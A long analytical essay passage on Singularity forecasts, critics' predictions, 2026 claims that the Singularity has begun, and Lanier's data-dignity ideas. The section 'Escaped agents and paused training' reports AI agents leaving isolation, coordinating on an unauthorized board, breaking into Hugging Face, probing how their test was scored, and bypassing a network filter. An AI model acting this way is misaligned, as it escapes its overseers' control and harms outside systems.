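Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another old joke, that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. In their data, 34 per cent of the predictions labelled expert and 39 per cent of the rest were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. A date that close makes a researcher's work look relevant, but the researcher may retire before it arrives. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The resemblance is little cause for concern, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date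 was fairly near when it was made.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public data did not record who was an expert. The two had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong drew up a new breakdown by occupation.

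| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the people trying to build human-level AI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to say it was 10 to 25 years away. They may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon.

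The most lasting part of the 2012 paper is its distinction between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long a known kind of work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when it would be proved. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it suggests that machines can now supply some of the insights on which a forecast of machine intelligence depends, though it doesn't make it any easier to predict when those insights will come.

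### Marking the critics

Critics have risked fewer dates, but some of their statements can be marked in the same way.

| Critic | Prediction | Date | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter (1979) | A program that beats everyone at chess will have general intelligence | The day one does | Wrong (1997) |
| Kapor (2002) | No machine passes a two-hour Turing test | End of 2029 | Open |
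| Pinker (2008) | No reason to expect a Singularity | None | Cannot be marked |
| Hofstadter (2008) | Probably no Singularity for a couple of centuries | About 2200 | Open, but he has given it up |
| Allen and Greaves (2011) | No Singularity by 2045 | 2045 | Open |
| Brooks (2018) | No robot understands people as a six-year-old does | End of 2049 | Open |
| Marcus (2022) | No human-level AI by 2029 | 2029 | Open |

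The psychologist Steven Pinker told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He compared it with jet packs and underwater cities, which people had also imagined. He gave no date, so no event can prove him right. His reason, that processing power is not pixie dust, has held up only in part. Language models needed new designs as well as faster chips, but they improved far more from sheer computing power than his remark suggested.

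Hofstadter took part in the same survey and doubted that a Singularity would happen within the next couple of centuries. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI systems had overturned some of his deepest beliefs, and that he now feared machines might soon leave humanity behind. His change of mind does not settle a prediction that spans centuries, but it is a kind of test, because it shows that AI in 2023 was very different from what he had expected by then.

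Ramez Naam, who was still sceptical about an intelligence explosion in 2026, told Popular Science that AI was not trending towards general ability at all and that engineers were only building better specialized systems. He noted that IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz, could not play chess. This was accurate in 2014 but a poor guide to the next decade, since a single language model can now answer quiz questions, write programs and play a passable game of chess. The article also said that, with few exceptions, building very intelligent machines requires understanding the human brain, but the builders of these models did not take that approach.

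In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges will each question the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must persuade at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the real people. The longest games in Jones and Bergen's experiments lasted 15 minutes, so their results do not settle the bet, though they seem to favor Kurzweil.

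Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks for decades, offered Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022. He listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose into a form a computer can check. Marcus would concede if AI could do three of them. Musk did not take the bet. AI has since made great progress with proofs but very little with cooking in unfamiliar kitchens.

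Brooks keeps the most systematic record of skeptical predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about robots, self-driving cars and AI. He marked each one "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 31 December 2049, when he would be 95. He leaves the original dates in place and adds dated comments as the predictions come due. This is good practice, but he grades his own predictions. For example, he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later decided that it was large language models, which are a form of deep learning.

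A prediction that the singularity won't happen soon can therefore be scored once somebody attaches a year to it, while a prediction that it will never happen can only be refuted. Years without a singularity also support the critics less than they may think. Suppose a believer gives the event a 5 per cent chance every year and a critic gives it half a per cent. Ten years without it favour the critic by only about 1.6 to 1, because the believer also thought it more likely than not that those years would pass without it. If the event came in the eleventh year, the whole record would favour the believer by about 6 to 1, and the believer could still come out ahead if it came decades later.

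### Announcements that it has begun

In 2026 several people in the technology business said that the Singularity had begun. Musk wrote on X in January that we had entered it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*. Altman said the same on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, adding that he had waited for this his whole life. In January 2025 he had written that he was near the Singularity but unsure which side he was on, and that June he had published an essay saying that the takeoff had started.

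Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the Singularity to 1 January. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison says the company opened its event the day before, 29 April, by declaring it day 119 of the Singularity. The claim reached a wider public on 19 August, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published a letter to Stripe's investors. In the letter, Stripe (2026) calls the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, but says it chose 1 January because it saw "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the number of new firms.

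Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to economists and finance officials of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. In the speech, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he says that we are evidently in the early stages of the Singularity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* quotes him as saying that convincing evidence had appeared this year. He pointed to AI's progress on hard problems in mathematics, physics and biology, and expected better AI to speed up discoveries that in turn make better AI possible.

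All of these speakers have a stake in the answer. Musk, Altman and Clark run companies that sell AI, and Stripe counts most of the leading AI companies among its customers. Stripe also cites the Singularity's unpredictability as a reason to stay private. The speakers could still be right, so their claims need testing against the meaning of "Singularity".

| Meaning of "the Singularity has begun" | Has it happened by late November 2026? |
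|---|---|
| Long-run trends have turned sharply upwards (Stripe) | Arguably, for new firms |
| AI has started to speed up AI research and science (Clark) | Probably, to a modest degree |
| AI development has outrun human control | Not in general, though some systems have escaped containment |
| Our models of the future must be discarded (Vinge) | Disputed |
| A machine far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity (Good) | No |
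| People have merged with computers and multiplied their intelligence (Kurzweil) | No |

The researchers at the University of Sydney answered Altman with a stricter definition, which they attribute to Vinge and which requires machines to exceed human intelligence and improve themselves repeatedly. They acknowledged that models already write code and produce training data for their successors, but objected that people still start every round of training. That is a good reason to deny that this process runs by itself. Their claim that "Singularity" has a precise meaning is less convincing, since Vinge also allowed for one that starts from improved human brains, and Kurzweil defines the term differently.

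Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then went through several definitions himself. He found no age of abundance, no merger of people with machines and no intelligence far beyond ours. Employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. He also denied that AI had escaped human control. A person at OpenAI had started the test in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and physically isolating them from the internet would have stopped them.

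Marcus is right about the stricter definitions, but much of his evidence shows only that the Singularity is not complete, while Altman and Clark say that it has started. The record on control is also less reassuring than he suggests. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 essay, describes how hundreds of agents left a supposedly isolated environment without anybody noticing, although people could have prevented it.

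Almost nothing could refute the claim that the singularity has begun. Altman has described the transition as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, and such a curve has no distinct starting date. Stripe chose 1 January after the fact, and could just as reasonably have chosen the month ChatGPT appeared.

Clark at least gave a figure, taken from one of Anthropic's economic models. Under certain conditions, the model has American output rising from $30.77 trillion now to about $44 trillion in 2030. That is growth of about 9 per cent a year, whereas growth of 2 per cent would bring output to about $33 trillion. Ireland grew at about 9 per cent a year in the late 1990s, and China did so for decades, without a singularity in either country, though such growth would be extraordinary for an economy as large and rich as America's. Clark presented the figure as an extreme scenario,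 so output of $34 trillion in 2030 would not contradict him.

His own forecasts suggest that he was using the word in a mild sense. In May 2026 *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) carried a short story in which he tried to imagine a good Singularity. That month he also put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor without any human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Unless he changed his mind a great deal by October, he was not telling the IMF that Good's loop had begun to run on its own.

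### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts usually give dates for human-level AI rather than for the Singularity itself, and their definitions of human-level AI differ so much that the dates cannot be compared directly.

| Source | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
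| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than strong professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

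In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, listed between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each of these two AGI questions. The earlier date is for a single system that passes a fairly easy Turing test, does well on a mathematics exam and a test of common-sense language, and learns an old video game. The later date is for a system that passes a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, answers expert questions, writes difficult programs and assembles a model car from the instructions. A system could meet all of these criteria without being good at scientific research.

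The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set a much higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The machine has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The expert panel put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent, and their median year of 2050 assumes that it does. The two answers imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, so the date at which the panel thinks it more likely than not must be later. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

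The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, companies build a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The group's own median dates were somewhat later. The scenario depends most on automated programming greatly speeding up AI research, which Thorstad and other critics dispute. The first step will be easy to check because March 2027 is close.

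Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. For a question about occupations instead of tasks, the combined answer was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

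## Lanier on who is paid and who is responsible

AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the dates they gave leave out the possibility that people will decide to slow down or stop. Lanier thinks such decisions matter more than any trend. At the end of his 2000 manifesto, he agreed with his opponents that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes. But he insisted that individual people doing specific things would be responsible for whatever happened, and he called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

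Lanier was attacking technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. To show that people would stay in control, he sketched three futures in which tiny robots are everywhere. In the first, the robots run old software such as Linux. In the second, they evolve no faster than natural organisms. In the third, they soon do new things but depend on people. He left out the future the forecasters have in mind, in which robots soon do new things without depending on people.

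An outcome can be predictable even if people are responsible for every step towards it. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to take the car, yet a traffic engineer can predict the jam days ahead. Vinge argues for inevitability in the same way, since he expects people to build the machines because their rivals will if they don't. Lanier's point refutes the view that technology builds itself, but Vinge's argument assumes only that people will keep competing.

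A forecast about people's choices can change those choices. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that automation would soon leave most people with more leisure than they knew what to do with. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues observe that Keynes helped prevent this, because his later work persuaded governments to aim for full employment. Labour's share of national income then stayed high for about forty years.

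### The people behind the machine

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier turned the argument about responsibility into one about money. He coined the term "Siren Servers" for the huge computers that companies such as Google and Facebook use to collect other people's data, keep the profits and pass on the risks. Translators are his favourite example of the people who get no share of those profits.

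For decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact set of rules for translating between languages. In the 1990s, a group at IBM succeeded by matching new sentences with phrases from a huge collection of human translations. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, points out that such services need new examples every day because slang and current events keep changing. The companies take these examples from millions of translators without their knowledge or any payment, and the translators' incomes fall as customers turn to the free service. Unlike the makers of buggy whips, whose product was no longer needed, translators are losing work that the services still depend on.

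The usual reply is that translators get free services in return. Lanier answers that such benefits are no help to someone who falls ill. A musician who lives from one performance to the next earns nothing when her child is sick, whereas wages and property let people save for bad times. This is a good reason for people to have a secure income, but it doesn't show that the income should come from their data.

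The book also covers a future with more complete automation. In the excerpt *Share the Digital Wealth*, Dyson and Lanier imagine home robots that sew dresses from designs found online. Fashion designers could still make a living if the system recorded whose design each robot used. Lanier argues that an honest economy will last as long as people are paid for the work machines cannot do.

In March 2020, Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* in Wired. They described the ideology as the belief that a small technical elite can and should build systems that become independent of most people and eventually replace them. They did not deny that the algorithms worked, but suggested describing the same technology differently. When a program learns to distinguish cats from dogs, one can say that many people supplied examples that together define how cats and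 dogs look, rather than that a machine is learning to see.

*How AI Fails Us*, which Weyl co-wrote, also argues that the goal of autonomy concentrates power. Engineers who want to show that a machine is intelligent by itself have a reason to put more resources into it and involve fewer people. The paper estimates that about 150 employees directed the billion dollars behind OpenAI's GPT-3, or nearly $7 million each, and finds roughly the same ratio at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. The comparison supports Lanier's view of responsibility better than it supports the paper's view of economics, because a decision made by 150 people is fairly easy to trace.

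Lanier's best-known statement of the idea is *There Is No A.I.*, an essay in The New Yorker in April 2023. He proposed thinking of a large model as a form of social collaboration, in which the program finds connections between things people have made. He thought this view would also make AI safer. In a later essay from USC Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he argues that people who picture AI as a creature look for the right words to persuade it not to harm them, as in old stories about genies. People who see it as a collaboration can instead look for malicious or incompetent contributions and remove their influence.

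He returned to this in a lecture at Brown University on 23 April 2026. According to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026), he complained that leaving out the contributors makes AI look like a "super alien angel" that will save or kill us. He proposed scientific citation as a better model. Scientists name their sources partly out of fairness, but also so that others can check where a claim came from, a reason that has nothing to do with pay.

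### How data dignity would work

Lanier calls the practical version of this idea data dignity. A system would have to trace which contributions shaped a result, decide how much each was worth, and pay the contributors. In his 2013 book, Lanier relied on links for the tracing. Lucas explains in *Xanadu as Phalanstery* that Lanier took the idea from Ted Nelson's Project Xanadu, a design from the 1960s in which nobody copies a file and every link works in both directions. If you quoted my page, my page would record it, and I could receive a small payment.

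Links cannot trace a language model's output to its sources, because training turns billions of documents into one set of numbers. In *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, Lanier (2023) therefore wants software to calculate how much particular inputs influenced a result. In *There Is No A.I.* he imagined someone asking for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. A few painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers might turn out to have been uniquely important to the film, and they would get credit and perhaps money. He suggested starting with these exceptional contributors and including more people later.

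Suppose a customer pays $1.00 for the translation of a Portuguese lease (all numbers here are invented). The company trained the model on a vast general collection and on work by three specialists. Ana and Bruno contributed nearly identical sets of translated leases, and Carla contributed a legal glossary. The table shows what the translation would be worth if the company had trained the model without some of the specialists' work.

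| Specialists included | Value of the translation |
|---|---|
| None | 40 cents |
| Ana, Bruno or both | 70 cents |
| Carla only | 52 cents |
| Carla with Ana, Bruno or both | $1.00 |

If each specialist were paid the value the translation loses without that person's work, Carla would earn 30 cents, and Ana and Bruno would earn nothing. Removing either Ana's or Bruno's work alone doesn't lower the translation's value, because their leases do the same job, but removing both would lower it by 48 cents.

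In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fairer method, which adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each adds on arrival. Ana adds 30 cents in the two orders where she comes first, 48 cents when she comes after Carla but before Bruno, and nothing in the other three. Her average is 108/6, or 18 cents. Bruno also gets 18 and Carla gets 24, so the shares total the 60 cents that the specialists added. If the company sets aside a quarter of its revenue for contributors, the specialists share 15 cents of the customer's dollar (4.5 cents each for Ana and Bruno, and 6 for Carla). The other 10 cents go to everyone in the general collection.

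Shapley's method needs the value of every possible combination. Three specialists have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, and nobody can train a billion language models. Researchers therefore use approximations. An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training passage counted slightly more, without retraining the model. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions on models with up to 52 billion adjustable numbers. They found that influence was usually spread over many passages. When they reversed the order of the key phrases in a passage, its estimated influence fell almost to zero, so a royalty based on these estimates might be paid for one wording of a fact but not another.

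In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched a model's entire training text for the passages that most influenced its factual answers. Often these were not the passages that stated the facts. A payment system would then have to choose between paying the author who reported a fact and paying another writer whose text made the model more likely to repeat it. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, avoids this choice by searching trillions of words of training text for passages that an answer repeats exactly. The search takes seconds, but a match does not prove that the model got the words from that passage. These tools could help readers check an answer, as Lanier wants, long before they are accurate enough to settle payment disputes.

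The payments might also be tiny. If a company with revenue of $50 billion a year split a fifth of it among a billion contributors, each would get $10 a year (these numbers are invented too). Contributors would have a reason to flood the internet with text written to look influential. Companies might avoid the charge by training on old books or on text generated by other models.

Single contributors would have little bargaining power. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, expected the dominant companies to resist paying for data because they benefit from treating it as free. They suggested competition, regulation or a labour movement for data as a counterweight. In the example, neither Ana nor Bruno could demand anything alone, but a union that could withdraw the work of both could demand up to 48 cents.

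Collective bargaining also answers an objection that P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* takes from the writer Matt Prewitt. He argues that treating a person's data as private property makes little sense, because it is valuable mainly for predicting the behaviour of people they associate with. A person's genetic test, for example, reveals a good deal about their sister. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a law that creates coalitions to bargain for millions of members, who vote on decisions and can leave for another coalition.

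Some contributors have already won money without any such system. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The payment was for copies the company got from pirate libraries, regardless of how much each book had influenced the model. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which requires no payment.

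### Ford's argument that automation would destroy demand

Lanier also thought that economic growth depends on a strong middle class of consumers. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, had already used a similar idea as an objection to the Singularity in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009).

1. Automating most routine jobs requires less advanced technology than the Singularity does, so it will happen first.
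2. Most people get the money they spend from their jobs.
3. Mass automation will therefore leave businesses with too few customers.
4. Without customers, nobody will have a reason to pay for the research that the Singularity still needs.

No company can prevent this alone. A company that automates saves on wages and loses hardly any of its own customers, so each has a reason to automate even though automation harms them all. Ford's argument relies on competition, as Vinge's does, but Ford concludes that competition would cut progress short.

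The weak step in the argument is the inference that lost wages mean lost demand. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages and $40 in profits. If workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend 40 per cent, together they spend $73. If automation moves $40 from wages to profits, consumer spending drops to $51, but savings rise from $27 to $49, nearly all of it the owners'. If those savings pay for computers and research, total demand does not fall, and more money goes into the technology the Singularity depends on.

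Ford can reply that investors expect to sell to somebody eventually. That is true of most investment, but some buyers don't depend on wages. Governments might pay for AI research out of fear of one another, and companies might buy it from each other. The collapse in demand might also come too late to stop the research, which has to continue only until machines can do it cheaply themselves.

Others doubt that jobs would disappear for good. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish displacement, in which machines take over tasks, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two were roughly in balance from 1947 to 1987. Since then displacement has been faster and reinstatement slower, so history supports Ford's critics less than it once did. If machines could also do the new tasks, reinstatement would no longer offset displacement.

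Ford proposed to keep demand alive by taxing businesses and paying people an income, with larger payments for those who continued their education. Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors hoped that paid data work would provide income and a sense of meaning where traditional jobs had disappeared. If either remedy worked, people would have money to spend, which would remove Ford's obstacle to the Singularity. His argument is therefore a warning about one economic policy rather than a limit on technology. It remains untested because employers have not automated most jobs.

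### Escaped agents and paused training

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

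Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

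Lanier's supporters can point out that people built the agents, gave them tools, set the test, failed to isolate them properly and then stopped the training. The incident also fits Lanier's 2014 thought experiment about swarms of cheap drones killing people. He said it would make little difference whether terrorists or an AI controlled the drones, because the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. For OpenAI's agents, the equivalent was the internet connection.

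Lanier's opponents can cite the same attack. Nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face or to organize themselves, and nobody stopped them at the time. The algorithm mattered more than it does in the drone example, because the agents found a route to the outside world that their makers believed they had closed. A more capable system will probably find more such routes.

Both sides are right because responsibility is different from control. A haulage firm is responsible when the brakes fail on a lorry it should have serviced, even if nobody could have stopped the lorry. Lanier treats the two as the same when he writes in the manifesto that machine autonomy is no different from "the abdication of human responsibility". OpenAI had not given up its responsibility on purpose. It made a mistake about isolation and lost control for a while, but was still responsible.

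The pauses also show that one company can stop, which a strict determinist would have to deny. But Vinge's claim is about what rivals do. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If ten developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 per cent.

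An agreement would change that calculation, because the developers would no longer decide independently. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman agreed that this was necessary. A pause of a few weeks in one company is weak evidence that such an agreement would hold for years when companies could make so much money by breaking it.

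### An unfair future can still arrive

Most of what Lanier says about pay and credit concerns how people should build AI and share its benefits. Someone could agree with all of it and still expect the Singularity in 2045. A machine-designed chip runs just as fast whether or not the engineers whose work trained the machine received royalties. Data dignity might delay the Singularity by making data expensive, or hasten it by encouraging people to contribute better data.

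Lanier nearly concedes this in the USC Annenberg essay, where he writes that seeing AI as a creature and seeing it as a collaboration are equivalent from a strictly technical point of view. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, a column about Lanier's appearance on the podcast StarTalk, Boran (2026) also accepts that the new description changes nothing technically. Technically equivalent descriptions must predict the same abilities, so choosing to describe AI as a collaboration cannot show that machines will fail to surpass people.

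One argument in *The Myth Of AI* does bear on whether the forecast is true. Lanier says an accelerating traveller cannot know he will arrive soon if he knows neither the distance nor the terrain. This is a fair objection to predicting a date with confidence, though it gives no reason to expect a late arrival rather than an early one.

His claim that AI always needs people can also be tested. It was true of translation programs in 2014, but not of every program. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became better than the best existing programs. People wrote its code and gave it the rules. Language models can similarly learn from their own attempts at a proof when a program such as Lean checks the result, though people first supplied the mathematics and built the checker. If machines come to need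 fewer and fewer new examples from people, the translators will still have a claim to payment for their past work, but they will no longer be able to bargain by withholding new translations.
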